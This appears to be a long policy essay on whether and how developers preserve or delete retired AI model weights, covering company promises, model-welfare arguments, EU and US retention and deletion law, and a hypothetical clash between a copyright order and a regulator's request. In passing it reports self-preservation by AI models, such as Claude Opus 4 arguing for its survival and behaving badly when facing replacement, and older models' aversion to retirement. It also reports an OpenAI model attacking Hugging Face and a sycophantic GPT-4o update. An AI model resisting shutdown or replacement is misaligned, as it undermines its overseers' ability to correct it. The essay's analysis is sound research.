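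The main argument for keeping the model is that destroying it removes evidence. Investigators may need the model to learn why the evaluators missed the danger and whether other models have the same capability. Engineers may need it to build a filter that catches the harmful requests. Transcripts would meet only some of these needs. Destruction also protects the public only from the copies the developer can reach. If a thief already has the weights, deleting the other copies would leave defenders unable to study the model the thief has. The developer might also retrain a similar model from its code and data, unless it destroyed those too.

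None of this fully answers the fifth step. Suppose a theft would lead to a million deaths. With a 0.12% chance of theft, keeping the model would cause about 1,200 deaths on average, so the research would have to save more lives than that to justify keeping it. With a 1.1% chance, the average would rise to about 11,000. For a danger on that scale, Häggström is right that good storage may not be good enough, and that a promise made years earlier shouldn't decide the matter. If other people can soon build an equally dangerous model, destroying this one would prevent less harm, and research on it could help defend against the others.

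A developer also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, since deletion would destroy the evidence of its own mistakes. People outside the company should therefore make the decision. They could order the developer to lock the model away immediately and give investigators a few months to study it in a sealed facility. After that, they would require deletion unless someone could show that answering a specific question still required the weights. If even a few months looked too dangerous, they should order immediate deletion and keep only the transcripts and test records that would not help anyone rebuild the model.

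## What developers have promised to preserve

Anthropic made the promise that Häggström objected to in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which it published in November 2025. The company committed to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a social media post by its chief executive. Several other developers publish the weights of some models, which preserves those models even without a promise.

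### What Anthropic's promise covers

The promise about public models has no start date, so it appears to include models that Anthropic had already retired, such as Claude 1, which customers lost access to in November 2024. Anthropic doesn't confirm that it still had those weights, though the promise suggests that it did. The words "moving forward" seem to apply only to internal models, so a model that Anthropic's staff relied on in 2024 but never released may not be covered. Anthropic also doesn't define "significant", so it decides which internal models count.

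Anthropic also promises to write a post-deployment report on each model it retires and to keep the report with the weights. Staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences. It tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral. They included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

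Anthropic gives four reasons for these measures:

1. Some Claude models have taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
2. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one arrives.
3. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
4. Models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

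The third reason is the case for a testing archive. The first rests on results such as those for Claude Opus 4, which argued for its own survival in fictional scenarios. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when a scenario offered none, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls concerning behaviour. Anthropic thinks models may behave better if it retires them in ways they find less worrying, but it reports no test of whether keeping the weights has this effect.

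In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called these commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. He also thought them small, since he had assumed and hoped that Anthropic was already keeping its weights. To address the time limit, his main practical suggestion was that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company closed and hold them until they were safe to release.

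### What the promise leaves out

Anthropic's commitment covers much less than a complete snapshot.

| Part of a complete snapshot | Covered by the commitment? |
|---|---|
| Released weights | Yes |
| Fallback models | Yes, if Anthropic released them |
| Base and helpful-only versions, training checkpoints | Only if they count as models in significant internal use |
| Rounded weights, as served | Unclear |
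| Tokenizer, architecture and inference code | Not mentioned, but necessary for running the model |
| System prompts | Not mentioned, though Anthropic publishes some of them |
| Safeguards, thresholds and routing rules | Not mentioned |
| Scaffolds and tools | Not mentioned |
| Test environments, results and transcripts | Only the retirement interviews and Anthropic's analysis of the deployment |

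*Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether the commitment could benefit AI systems, treats "weights" as shorthand that includes the architecture and inference code. This reading is reasonable because Anthropic says it wants to be able to make past models available again, and the weights alone would not be enough. But it doesn't cover the old prompts and safeguards, since Anthropic could bring a model back with new ones and still keep its promise.

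The commitment also gives outsiders no right to run a preserved model and no way to check that Anthropic still has it. It includes no published fingerprint, audit or proof of retention.

With access to a retired model's weights, researchers could interview it years later and vary who asks the questions. Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes doubted that Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers in its retirement interview were typical of the model. One suggested that outsiders should conduct some of the interviews, because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz doubts that either setting reveals the model's real preferences, and would like many interviews in different settings.

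### Claude Opus 3 and the models retired since

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users. Others can request API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. After Opus 3 expressed a wish in its interviews to keep sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

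The API is more useful to testers than the chat application because they can send the same prompts without the application's system prompt. But Anthropic decides who gets access and can end the arrangement. It chose Opus 3 because of the model's distinctive character and popularity with users and researchers, and made no similar promise for other models.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired seven more models: Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. The company's list of retirements doesn't mention continued access to any of them, but it doesn't mention the continued access to Opus 3 either, so the omission is only weak evidence that access has ended. Anthropic says there that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

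Opus 4 is a particular loss for outside testers because Anthropic itself cites it as a model that misbehaved when it faced replacement. Ordinary customers have been unable to run it through Anthropic's API since 15 June 2026. Testers who wanted to check those results with better-designed scenarios would need Anthropic's permission or another platform that still offered the model.

Anthropic attributes the lack of access to cost, saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in proportion to their number. Tessera and Janus, who founded Anima Labs, a small research group that opposes model retirements, dispute this in *On Deprecations* (2025). They argue that an old model needs fewer chips as demand for it falls, and that most of the remaining cost is software upkeep. Amazon Bedrock customers can already pay in advance for dedicated capacity, so they could cover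 the cost of the old models they use. Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have also offered to help set up a foundation to look after retired models while protecting the developer's trade secrets.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He considers the costs real, because engineers have to keep every old model compatible with changing systems, but he thinks Anthropic should maintain access to its major releases, even if that access is slower and more expensive. Neither side gives the figures needed to resolve the disagreement.

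In 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have, repeated the company's promise to keep deployed models' weights for as long as Anthropic exists. The Decoder reported this as one of several commitments the company makes to Claude itself. The constitution allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, while the 2025 commitment lists none. Anthropic also expects to revise the constitution in important ways, which makes it a less stable document for a promise meant to last decades.

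### OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

On 1 May 2025, as OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a farewell post that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future", according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. This goes further than Anthropic's commitment in that Altman expected people outside the company to receive the weights, but it is otherwise weaker. It covers only one model, sets no date, and doesn't specify which version OpenAI would keep, although GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions behaved differently. Altman also mentioned no other part of the system, so the historians might receive the model without the prompts and filters that ChatGPT's users encountered.

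In another remark, Altman discussed releasing weights but made no promise about old models. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. OpenAI did publish the weights of two models that August, but both were new.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how strongly some users can feel about losing a model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that many users disliked the new model's colder manner. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

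OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. The company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could still have been several hundred thousand people. Developers kept access through the API, where the last versions are due to shut down in January 2027.

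Many of these users wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o. Lify, an independent developer, instead asked whether OpenAI keeps or deletes a retired model's weights, in an open letter on the company's forum titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*. Lify also wanted OpenAI to publish a policy, to document a major model's behaviour and known limitations before retiring it, and to give researchers and civil society a formal period for comment. The forum thread shows no reply from OpenAI.

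Lify's requests are modest, and meeting them would help later testers considerably. With a published policy, researchers would know whether a retest is possible. During a review period, they could collect sample answers and point out missing records. OpenAI could do all of this without keeping GPT-4o running, so the cost of serving old models is no reason to refuse.

### Other developers

Mowshowitz's remark that Anthropic had gone beyond other AI companies is one writer's observation from November 2025, so he may have missed some promises, and others may have come later. In April 2026, he wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Anthropic was the only lab trying to address model welfare at all. That is a narrower point, because a company can have good reasons to keep old weights without any concern for the models' welfare.

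Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. Anyone can keep a copy of Llama 3.1, so its survival doesn't depend on Meta preserving it. Publication protects only the versions a company chooses to release. Google, for example, publishes its Gemma models but not its Gemini models. When Google retires a Gemini model, customers learn when their access will end and which model will replace it, but not whether Google has kept the weights.

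xAI has released some older models after replacing them. In August 2025, Elon Musk announced that the company had published the weights of Grok 2.5, which he described as its best model of the previous year, and said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Releasing each model after a delay gives outsiders access without the developer having to approve them. But the delay is only safe if someone first checks whether the old model is still dangerous.

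### Model welfare and testing

Some people want AI companies to preserve models for the models' own sake. The case for a testing archive doesn't depend on this view. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Simon Willison dismissed the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about whether it stays in service, but said he was completely in favour of archiving model weights.

Even people who take model welfare seriously disagree about whether storing the weights does much for it. *Model weight preservation* supports Anthropic's commitment mainly as a precedent, because a company that avoids irreversible steps now may find it easier to treat future AI systems well, and to cooperate with them, if they turn out to have interests. The essay expresses much more doubt that storing the weights would help any being that exists today.

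Its main argument is an analogy with DNA. If scientists preserved a person's DNA and later used it to create a happy human with the same genes, the original person would not have survived. Model weights hold much more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, but the essay argues that even a perfect psychological copy in a distant galaxy would not save anyone from death.

The answer also depends on what, if anything, has the interests. It might be the model in general, a copy running on particular hardware, or the series of computations behind one conversation. Keeping a single file preserves neither the hardware copies nor the conversations. The essay cites estimates from three chatbots that preserving all the hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much as storing one set of weights, though such estimates are only a rough guide.

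Tessera and Janus object to retirement itself, even when the developer keeps the weights. They argue that a released model becomes part of relationships, communities and ongoing work, which dissolve or find substitutes once it is gone, and that restoring the weights years later would not restore these connections. They also point out that if nobody ever brings a model back, being able to do so is in practice no better than permanent retirement. Testers object to archives that never grant access for the same reason.

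A more recent Anima Labs essay, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. The essay is unfinished, and the lab's founders did not review it before publication. The lower aversion could also mean that Anthropic has trained its models to be more at ease with retirement, or only to give calmer answers about it. Researchers would have to run the same tests on old and new models to distinguish between these explanations.

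Up to this point, welfare advocates and testers want much the same archive. Both need the exact weights, the means to run them and a custodian that will outlast the developer. They differ on several other points:

| Question | Safety testing | Model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs access? | A few testers, for weeks at a time | For Anima Labs, the public, without interruption |
| Which versions matter most? | The deployed system and the helpful-only version | Mainly the models that people came to know |
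| Are old prompts, filters and test records necessary? | Yes, for a retest as deployed | Mostly not |
| May anyone modify the weights? | Only in a separate copy | Perhaps, if the model prefers it |
| May testers put the model under pressure? | Yes, often thousands of times | Perhaps not, if the model can suffer |

*Model weight preservation* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, both said they would prefer being modified to being preserved exactly. A modified model would be useless as evidence of what the original did, but a custodian could keep the original file untouched and make the changes in a copy.

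Repeatedly telling a model during experiments that it is about to be replaced might be wrong if the model has experiences that matter. On present evidence, this possibility is a reason to avoid repeating such tests needlessly, but it is too uncertain to justify giving up tests that could reveal a serious danger to people.

### How the promise handles hard cases

The most useful model for a later investigation may be one that the public never used. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a developer that never released such a model would have promised to preserve it only if staff had used it significantly. A model shelved right after failing its safety tests might not qualify, and the developer could delete it without breaking the promise.

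Anthropic has had a similar case, the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 behind the January 2026 incident. It is unclear whether a few evaluations count as significant internal use. A better promise would cover every model or checkpoint involved in a serious incident, and every finished model whose release the developer cancelled for safety reasons.

A promise to keep every released model is also ambiguous if the developer can change the model behind a name. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) explains that Anthropic treats each full model name in its API as a frozen snapshot, so a name such as `claude-opus-4-8` never silently switches to a successor. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names refer to levels of capability, and the checkpoint behind a name can change. If OpenAI promised to keep "every released model", it could keep only the last checkpoint behind each name and claim to have kept its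 promise.

GPT-4o is an example of what could be lost. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model in ChatGPT so flattering that Altman called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. The dated versions of GPT-4o in the API all come from 2024, so none of them includes the April update. According to Sources, 13 consolidated lawsuits include allegations about GPT-4o. An investigator studying how the model responded to a particular user would need the version that was running that day.

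Anthropic's model names have also sometimes been unclear. It released two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, in June and October 2024, and users nicknamed the second Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic uses that nickname in its commitments but still calls both versions Sonnet 3.5 in its list of retirements. Only the dates in their full names distinguish them. A promise to preserve models should therefore cover every set of weights deployed to users and identify each by its fingerprint.

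A developer can also keep a model in service but change the system around it. Opus 3 is still on claude.ai, but a user who tries it in 2027 will get the 2024 weights with whatever system prompt and filters Anthropic uses by then. The October 2026 version of the API also dropped the temperature-zero setting, so anyone repeating an old test that used it has to use an earlier version.

None of these changes would break Anthropic's promise, but they would prevent a retest of Opus 3 as deployed in 2024. To allow one, Anthropic would have to extend its promise to the prompts, settings and safeguards from that time.

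## What the law requires developers to keep and to delete

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep their models, which makes voluntary promises to keep them more important. These laws do require developers to keep documents about their models, usually for five or ten years. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand the model itself if it still exists, but other laws may force the developer to delete it.

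### Documents under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Companies may use other means, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

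Signatories to the Code must document each model when they release it and update the documents when the model changes. Measure 1.1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* requires them to keep earlier versions of the documents until ten years after the model's release. For Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, that period would end in August 2035, nine years after its retirement. Part of this duty also binds companies that reject the Code, because the Act requires a developer based outside the EU to have a representative there, who must keep the technical documentation for the same ten years.

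The Code's documentation form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. Its examples are a secure hash for a model distributed as files and a web address for a model offered as a service. The developer of a hosted model can therefore fill in the form without recording a hash of the weights, and the web address may lead to a different model a month later.

The most capable models also fall under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also keep more detailed documents to show the AI Office on request. Together, these records describe much of what a complete snapshot would contain.

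| Part of a complete snapshot | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Weights | Security while they exist, but no duty to keep them |
| Architecture | A detailed description |
| System prompt | The prompt itself, in the Model Report |
| Safeguard layer | A detailed description, including its limitations |
| Scaffold, tools and routing | A description of how the model fits into larger systems, as far as the developer knows |
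| Original tests | Methods, results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, surrounding systems, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. Measure 9.4, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires them to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. These records include the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, which would help an investigator decide what to retest.

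Five samples can show what an evaluation looked like, but checking a restored model can require hundreds. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it would be wise to ask before a model is retired, while the developer can still produce them.

The Code treats deletion as a normal end to a model's life. Developers must protect the weights until they publish them or have "securely deleted" them, so the duty continues after retirement if the weights still exist and remain private. The Institute's overview could suggest that the duty ends at retirement, because it describes the second endpoint as the model being decommissioned. Developers that preserve unpublished weights must keep paying to protect them, an expense they could end by deleting the weights.

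The Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption will eventually cover most old models, and a custodian should make a similar comparison with open models before lowering its security. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare two models when each is stronger in a different field, so a custodian should not rely on the exemption in that case.

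### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* lists two permitted grounds: checking whether a developer has complied with the Act when documents alone aren't enough to tell, and investigating systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models.

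The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft listed access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the final text kept both. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and to have every kind of access that the developer's employees have. This access is enough for either kind of retest, including a search through the model's internal activations.

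Two other provisions would help the Commission test an archived model. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer couldn't comply by restoring an old model on a machine that takes an hour to answer each question. It can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, which would help keep the questions secret.

The regulation has no rule on retired versions and does not require developers to preserve a model. Article 92 could be read to cover a retired model that the developer still has, and the case for that reading is fairly good. Neither text requires the model to still be on the market, and developers must give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. The Commission also has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and many models will be retired within that time. However, the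 Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach in the European market, and a retired model may have none. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case for access if it were checking whether the developer had complied with the Act while the model was on sale.

Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation forbids a developer to delete a model before the Commission requests access to it. Deleting it after a request would be much riskier, because a developer that fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's testing and safeguards, which would warn the developer that a request might follow. Neither text automatically stops the developer from deleting the model in the meantime.

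The Commission might be able to close this gap with an interim measure. The regulation allows one in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act. Its only example is keeping a model off the market, but the example is not meant to be exhaustive, so an order to preserve the weights would fit the wording. However, the Commission would have to find a likely breach before it had tested the model.

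Unreleased models are even harder to access. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 92 may therefore not cover a model that a developer shelved because it failed its safety tests, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Retention rules in three American states

The American rules on record-keeping are narrower. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, developers must explain what they removed and keep the full records for five years.

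New York's RAISE Act has the same five-year rule, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have been more useful to later testers than the amended law. The text published by the New York State Senate required large developers to keep their full safety protocol, with every revision, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the amendments brought the law closer to California's. The retention rule now covers the unredacted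 versions of published documents.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that developers must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions retention only for audit results.

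| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency | Every version of the model documentation | Until 10 years after release |
| EU Code, safety | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, surrounding systems, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
| EU Code, incidents | Incident records | At least 5 years |
| California and New York | Full versions of published safety documents | 5 years |
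| Illinois | The same, and full audit reports | 5 years, and deployment plus 5 years for audits |

Adding a fingerprint of the weights to any of these documents would take almost no effort. It wouldn't require the developer to keep the model, but if the model survived, investigators could use the fingerprint to check that they had the right file.

### Evidence for a lawsuit

American developers have a more general duty to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. It covers relevant electronic files, even those the company would normally delete, and nothing in the rule excludes model weights. If a company fails to take reasonable steps and loses files that it can't replace, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair any harm to the other side. If the company destroyed the files to keep them from its opponent, the judge may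 tell the jury to assume the files were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

Courts already apply a similar duty to products. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver sued over an airbag that had not opened in a crash. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because he had neither preserved the car nor warned General Motors in time for it to inspect the car. If someone claims that a chatbot's design caused an injury, the version that produced the conversation is like the car. The lawsuits over GPT-4o therefore probably oblige OpenAI to keep the relevant versions, though it has not publicly promised to. An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face also made legal claims foreseeable, so the company may have had little choice about keeping that model.

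In the best-known preservation order in an AI case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The order came in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others had brought against the company. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. The case shows that a court can override a company's deletion policy on a very large scale. No widely reported order has yet done the same for a retired model's weights, so it is still uncertain how far the duty to preserve extends to them.

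Preserved weights could be useful in court because Rule 34 lets one side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic files, and an expert could retest the model under a confidentiality order. But the judge would weigh the burden on the developer and might consider saved conversations sufficient. The developer would need to preserve only what the dispute concerned, such as the product's weights and system prompt, and could delete everything when the case ended. Researchers outside the case would have no right to use the model.

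The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give developers another reason to keep old models. It treats software, including AI, as a product if the software reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market. A developer could use an archived model to defend itself, though one that expects a retest to go badly might prefer to delete the model so that it has nothing to disclose.

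### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. It reasons that a company shouldn't profit from data it obtained unlawfully, and that deleting only the data would let the company keep most of the benefit.

In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar requirement in 2023 after the FTC accused it of recklessly using face recognition to look for shoplifters.

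These were small, specialised systems, and the companies settled, so we can infer little from the cases about how a court would treat a frontier model trained on trillions of words. Deleting the whole model might look disproportionate if 0.1% of those words came from an unlawful source. But the earlier orders covered models developed even partly from the data, and an order with the same wording would apply to a frontier model too. The developer would also have to delete the archived base model and helpful-only version, and perhaps any later models trained on the original model's output. Giving a copy to an escrow agent would not necessarily protect it, because a company usually has to delete files it controls even when someone else stores them.

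Deletion orders can include exceptions for investigations. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles, required the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The order exempted material that a government agency requested or that another law or court order required the company to keep. A similar exception would let a developer keep a model for a safety investigation but not for general research.

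### Personal data in the weights

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Whether this applies to archived weights depends mainly on whether the weights contain personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data as such, so a person can object to what the model writes but can't demand changes to the weights.

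The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, took a more cautious view that December. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it is insignificant, and wants authorities to judge this case by case. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority might order it to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself.

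Erasing one person from a trained model is difficult because no single part of the file holds that person's record. The developer can filter the person's name out of answers, which leaves the weights unchanged, or train the model to stop producing the information. Further training changes the weights, so doing this to the only archived copy would destroy the evidence the archive was meant to keep.

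Exceptions to the GDPR's right to erasure could let a company keep the original. The right doesn't apply where the company needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation. It also doesn't apply to scientific research or archiving in the public interest, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously harm it. A company needs safeguards and a real research purpose to claim this last exception, so it can't rely on merely calling its storage an archive.

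In some disputes, Article 18 lets a person require a company to keep their data but stop using it, an arrangement close to a sealed archive. Apart from storing the data, the company may then use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. Someone who believed that a chatbot had defamed them might prefer this to erasure, which would remove the evidence.

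### Copyright in the weights

If a model's weights contain copies of songs or books, keeping the model could infringe copyright even if nobody runs it. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found in November 2025 that the weights of OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made the models reproduce lyrics from nine well-known German songs.

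OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store particular texts. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics because users could extract them, and that storing a text as probabilities still counts as reproducing it. German law allows copying for text and data mining, which means analysing works for information such as patterns. The court found that this permission did not cover a model that had memorised whole lyrics. The ruling was open to appeal.

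A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached an apparently opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that these weights had never contained copies of the photographs. Getty received permission to appeal.

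The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court near-exact lyrics that the models had produced. The London case concerned an image model that did not store the works and a British rule about importing infringing copies. A court could accept both decisions by asking how much a particular model can reproduce. A Hungarian court has referred questions about Google's chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU copyright law binds the German courts.

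If the Munich approach prevails, every backup of a model that has memorised a protected text might be another unlawful copy. The archive would need permission from the rights holders or a legal exception. Filtering outputs, as Anthropic's prompt tries to do for song lyrics, can't solve the problem, because the court objected to the weights as well as the answers.

Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a judge can impound allegedly infringing copies during a case and order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition" at the end. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that contains its work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors settled for $1.5 billion and the destruction of pirated book files, and Anthropic kept its models. The judge had already found that training on the books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

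### One model under two orders

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in Europe in March 2027, retires it in May 2028 and keeps the weights. In July 2028, a court in Munich finds that the model has memorised dozens of songs and orders the developer to destroy its copies. In October, before the developer has done so, the Commission requests access to the model under Article 92. New tests on a related product suggest that the retired chatbot could have given dangerous help with biology, and the Commission wants to know whether the developer assessed that risk properly before release.

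The developer can't obey both orders in full, and it may find the copyright order more convenient. There are several ways to resolve the conflict.

| Way out | What the songwriters get | What the investigators get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now and keep the transcripts | Full compliance | Old records only | The new biology test is impossible |
| Remove the lyrics by further training | Probably most of what they want | A changed model | Its results may differ from the original's |
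| Buy a licence | Payment | The original model | Songwriters can refuse or ask a very high price |
| Postpone deletion | Compliance later | The original model | The developer still controls it |
| Seal the model under a court's supervision | No further use of the songs, and deletion later | The original model, for approved tests | Someone has to pay for it and keep it secure |

A licence is the simplest answer if the parties can agree on one. Otherwise, sealed custody seems best, because the songwriters mainly need the developer to stop exploiting their work, and the Commission needs the weights only for a limited set of tests. German courts can refuse to order destruction when it would be disproportionate, and can have a bailiff hold disputed goods until a case ends. Section 45 of the German Copyright Act also permits individual copies for use in proceedings before a court or public authority.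 Nobody appears to have tested these rules on a frontier model, and a bailiff would need a technical custodian to store the files.

The arrangement could work as follows:

1. The developer tells the Munich court about the Commission's request and asks it to suspend the destruction order for one copy.
2. An independent expert records the fingerprint of that copy, and the developer deletes the others.
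3. The custodian encrypts the copy and splits the key between the court's expert, the Commission and the developer, with any two parts enough to open it.
4. The Commission's experts run the biology tests in a sealed environment. They may not ask for lyrics or use the model for anything else.
5. When the investigation ends, the key holders destroy their parts of the key and the custodian deletes the file. The Commission keeps the test records and the fingerprint.

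The court needs to set a deadline for deleting the temporary copy, or the copy could become permanent. It could base that deadline on the time limit for fines. If the suspected breach ended when the model was retired, the Commission would have five years, until May 2033, to impose a fine. Its request for access in October 2028 restarts the five years, which moves the limit to October 2033. Later steps in the investigation could restart the period again, but the limit can't go beyond May 2038, not counting time during which a decision is before the EU's Court of Justice. The court could therefore order deletion by October 2033 and require the Commission to justify any extension.

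If the FTC or a data protection authority had ordered the deletion, the developer would ask that body for the exception, but the rest of the process could stay much the same. In every case, the weights must still exist when the second order arrives. If the Commission had made its request after the developer deleted the model to comply with the Munich court's order, there would have been nothing to seal. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to notify the AI Office, for example 90 days before they delete the weights of any model that has been on the market, even when a court has ordered the deletion.
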